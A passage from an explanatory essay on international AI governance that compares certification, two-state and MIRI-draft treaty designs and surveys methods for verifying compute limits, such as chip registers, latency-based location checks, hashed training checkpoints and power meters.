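3. National regulators examine the companies. The organisation would do this only at a government's request, for example in a small country without enough experts of its own.
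4. The organisation audits the governments. It checks whether each has adopted the standards and has a regulator capable of enforcing them, then certifies those that pass.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell them chips.

Under this scheme, OpenAI would explain a planned training run to American officials, and the international auditors would later examine how those officials handled it. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits governments. It can't ground an airline, but if a country fails to meet the organization's standards, the US aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines from American airports. China and the European Union have related rules.

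Trager and colleagues think this would protect commercial secrets better than international inspections of companies, because the national regulator acts as a firewall. Secrecy would still complicate changes to the computation threshold. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the threshold should fall, but explaining why could tell competitors what to look for. The United States could recommend a new figure without giving its reasons, as intelligence agencies sometimes share a conclusion without revealing its source. However, China would have little reason to accept it.

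A more serious weakness is that the auditors mostly examine the regulator's work rather than the data centres. A government that wanted its leading company to win could keep a well-staffed regulator and tell it to ignore the company's violations. The scheme also excludes military AI, which Trager and colleagues thought would need separate and slower negotiations.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But they add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen, and the FATF itself said that many countries with good laws were still not enforcing them well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still describes the FATF as a useful model for AI, because governments could review one another's rules for chip sellers and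 cloud companies without a formal treaty.

### Whether trade penalties coerce

A country that loses its certificate keeps all its legal rights, but it may have little choice but to comply. The FATF has about 40 members, yet it and its regional partners apply its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list". Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A finance minister facing a loss that large will probably change the law, whatever voters think.

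In Krasner's terms, such a system is part contract and part coercion. It is closest to a contract when a country refuses only what could harm its own people. A government that turns away unsafe aircraft is protecting the people under the flight path, and one that turns away an untested AI model can make a similar argument. But the proposed import rule would go further, covering goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains. A furniture maker could break the rule because a foreign model had written its stock-control software.

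Refusing to sell chips is harder to describe as self-protection because it is meant to make the other country change its rules or to hold that country back. India faced this kind of pressure over nuclear technology for decades.

Trager and colleagues would also make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, each government hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that failed to punish a violator would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. This would make the system stronger but also more coercive, because a government that had no quarrel with an uncertified neighbour would still have to restrict trade with it.

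The pressure would also be uneven. Kenya could hardly ignore the loss of foreign chips and markets, but the organisation would hesitate to refuse the United States a certificate, because few countries could do without American chips and AI services. The organisation would have to give smaller countries votes on the standards to be fair to them, and it might have to give the largest countries permanent seats to keep them in. Trager and colleagues point to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

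### Checking a data centre without seeing its secrets

A suspicious rival would not accept a regulator's certificate for long. The United States and China would each want their own evidence, and each would try to disclose as little as possible.

*National technical means* are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, which it uses without entering another state's territory. In past arms control treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's tools or hide things from them. An AI agreement could include the same promise without requiring states to admit foreign inspectors. But chips are harder to track than nuclear material because they give off no radiation that a border guard could detect.

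Chip records would help inspectors verify an agreement. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips by serial number and location, and inspectors would check samples of chips against it. They could do this under *managed access*, a practice from chemical weapons inspections that lets the host hide anything unrelated to the inspection.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip can be at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network might be busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established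 but invasive. It also suggests using export controls to test methods that governments might later need for an international agreement.

Countries that import chips may object to having location checks tested on them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking features or backdoors. A location check that only the seller's government controls would look like surveillance to the buyer, even if accepting the same check under a treaty would be a modest concession.

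The most ambitious methods would prove a statement about a training run while hiding its content. In one version, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and keeps the copies, but gives inspectors a *hash* of each one, a short code calculated from the file. The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Later, the inspectors pick some intervals at random, and a small group of computers repeats those parts of the training and reports only whether the results match. Both sides have examined these computers and guard them together. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

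This shows that the declared run is genuine, but not that it was the only one. Power meters could help detect undeclared runs, since they give an estimate of how much work the chips did. If the declared runs accounted for only four fifths of that work, the company would have to explain the rest.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these pieces into one framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centre was hidden. A cheat would choose whichever of these was easiest to get around, so the paper recommends six separate layers of checks, so that a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another. Three layers would use technology: security features in the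 chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three would depend on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and intelligence agencies.

Three independent layers that each caught cheating 40% of the time would together catch it 78% of the time. In the earlier example of two rival countries, that would be just enough to make cheating unprofitable even when the prize for rushing alone was 9. But the layers may not be independent in practice, because a government that controls both the building and the staff could tamper with the sensors and intimidate the whistleblowers.

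### What is ready and what is still research

| Method | What the other side could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Sites, their size, and whatever agents discover | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff are willing to reveal | Could begin soon, with uncertain results |
| Chip records and site visits | The number and type of chips | Familiar methods, but many existing chips are hard to trace |
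| Location checks by response time | Roughly where a chip is | Possible with existing technology |
| Power meters and repeated samples of training | How much work was done and whether the declaration is true | Research |
| Devices on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Research |
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip ran | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

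Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Part of the difficulty is that each side has to trust the equipment. A Chinese inspector would not rely on an American chip for accurate reports on other American chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that goes into and out of a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. The record would be raw evidence for later checks and would not by itself show that a company had followed the rules.

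Some research is more encouraging about the verification methods an agreement could eventually rely on. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* and, according to IAPS, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare commentary that builds on a report about international AI verification concludes that verification is possible but not trivial. Technical success would still leave the political question open. *How to Catch a GPU*, for instance, assesses only whether the methods could work, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

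Baker and colleagues' framework also covers only very large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It suits a threshold of 10²⁵ operations well but would not work for one of 10²².

### A draft treaty that accepts the costs

In their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, ask states to give up much more national control. They believe AI far beyond human ability could kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt that might last decades. They admit their treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI, and that it could expose secrets and help authoritarian governments, but they think the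 race they want to stop is more dangerous on every count that matters.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary companies. American and Chinese inspectors would review training runs, and inspectors from either country could refuse approval.

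An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the system. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the body's director could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The two strongest countries would keep much of their sovereignty, but other members would keep very little because amendments would bind them as soon as the Council agreed. India would probably object to this as it did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

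The draft recognises a sovereign right to withdraw after 12 months' notice, but a departing country would first have to remove or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Scher and colleagues concede that this goes beyond the exit terms they could find in earlier treaties. After leaving, the country would still be subject to "Protective Actions" if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These could include sabotage by hackers and, as a last resort, military strikes. They could also be used against countries that had never joined. The United States has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court over a much milder claim to authority over non-members.

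The research bans might be the most intrusive part. The draft would have officials interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this practical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how such checks might work and warns that someone could misuse them. Monitoring researchers makes Peter Thiel's fear of a surveillance state easier to understand than a register of chips does.

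Even this draft makes an important concession to sovereignty, because the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of a suspected secret data centre on its own soil. Such inspections require the agreement of the whole Council. Each country could still monitor the other with spies and satellites, and inspectors from both would be present at declared sites.

### Three versions of the training-run agreement

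The hypothetical training-run agreement can take three forms, which all keep the starting threshold of 10²⁵ operations but differ in who holds authority.

The *central authority* version adds enforcement to the original agreement by letting the international body order penalties, such as a ban on chip sales to a member that breaks the rules.

In the *certified regulators* version, companies declare their runs to their own governments, whose officials inspect the data centres. The international body audits those officials every two years. It may propose a lower threshold, which becomes law in a country only when that country adopts it. A country that does not adopt it within a year loses its certificate, and other members then restrict trade with that country.

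In the two-state version, the United States and China exchange declarations, and each lets the other's inspectors count chips and read power meters at declared sites. American companies could still insist on a warrant. The threshold stays fixed for three years, after which the agreement expires unless both governments renew it. No staff or secretariat has authority over either government.

| | Central authority | Certified regulators | Two-state deal | MIRI draft |
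|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides the threshold** | The international body | Each government, under pressure to follow the body's proposals | Both governments together | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| **Who inspects** | International inspectors | National officials, whom the body audits | Each state's inspectors visit the other | American and Chinese inspectors, with the technical body |
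| **Who punishes** | The body, through its members | Members, by restricting trade | The other state, by suspending its own promises | The Council, and members acting on their own |
| **Who may leave** | Any member, after a year's notice | Any member, at the cost of its certificate | Either state, after six months' notice | Any member, after 12 months and the loss of its large groups of chips |

The two-state deal is the closest to what the United States has already accepted, such as its incident channel with China. It has no institution that could act against American wishes, and if one side cheats, the other can do the same or leave. It would do the least for other countries. Australia, for example, would have no right to see the declarations. A company could also move a large run to a third country, though the two governments could partly close that gap by covering their companies' runs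 abroad.

Certifying regulators would cover far more countries and would probably suit the EU, which already has the necessary law. The Trump administration would dislike an international body that could publicly declare American regulation inadequate. It might dislike it less if the United States had a permanent seat and a veto, but other countries would then ask why their regulators should be tested when the United States could block any finding against its own.

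### Whether acceptable terms are too weak

Critics can reasonably argue that every clause that makes an agreement easier to sign also makes it easier to evade. The Council of Europe's convention supports this argument, since it exempts almost everything that worries people about the most advanced models. The MIRI draft also supports it, because its authors believe the draft would be strong enough to work but acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

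But some of these clauses weaken an agreement more than others. An expiry date does little harm and may even strengthen an AI agreement by forcing governments to update it. A right to leave also does fairly little harm if inspections continue throughout the notice period, because the other members get a warning before the departing country is free to act. However, one departure could set off others, and Trager and colleagues warn that their certification system might not survive the loss of a few large markets.

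Requiring consent to every new threshold does modest harm at first, but the harm grows each year. It might be tolerable over three years but ruinous over ten. A floor fixed in advance or an early expiry date would limit it.

An open-ended security exemption is the most harmful clause, because a government could evade the whole agreement by moving its largest training run to a military data centre. Drafters could narrow the exemption by letting governments keep secret what their military chips do, but not how many they have. If each country could keep 1,000 chips of the earlier kind away from inspectors, those chips would need almost ten months to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, compared with one month for 10,000 chips. A secret run would still be possible, but spies or whistleblowers would have some chance of noticing it in that time. The American and Chinese militaries would probably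 demand many more than 1,000 chips, and a larger allowance would make the agreement less effective.

National implementation is the hardest clause to judge because it depends on verification that is only partly ready. Using only satellites, interviews and chip counts, a country could detect a large undeclared data centre more easily than an undeclared training run in a declared one. A first agreement might therefore cover only the number and location of chips, with commitments about training added once inspectors could check them. The MIRI draft also includes a plan to start with transparency and build up to its full restrictions.

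A narrow agreement would not win over every government. The United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea treaty even after it was redesigned, and a government that rejects any outside scrutiny will also reject a count of its chips. For governments with narrower objections, the agreement has to be strict about the few things it covers. A short treaty that counts nearly every large group of chips would reassure a rival more than a long one that regulates all of AI but exempts the military.
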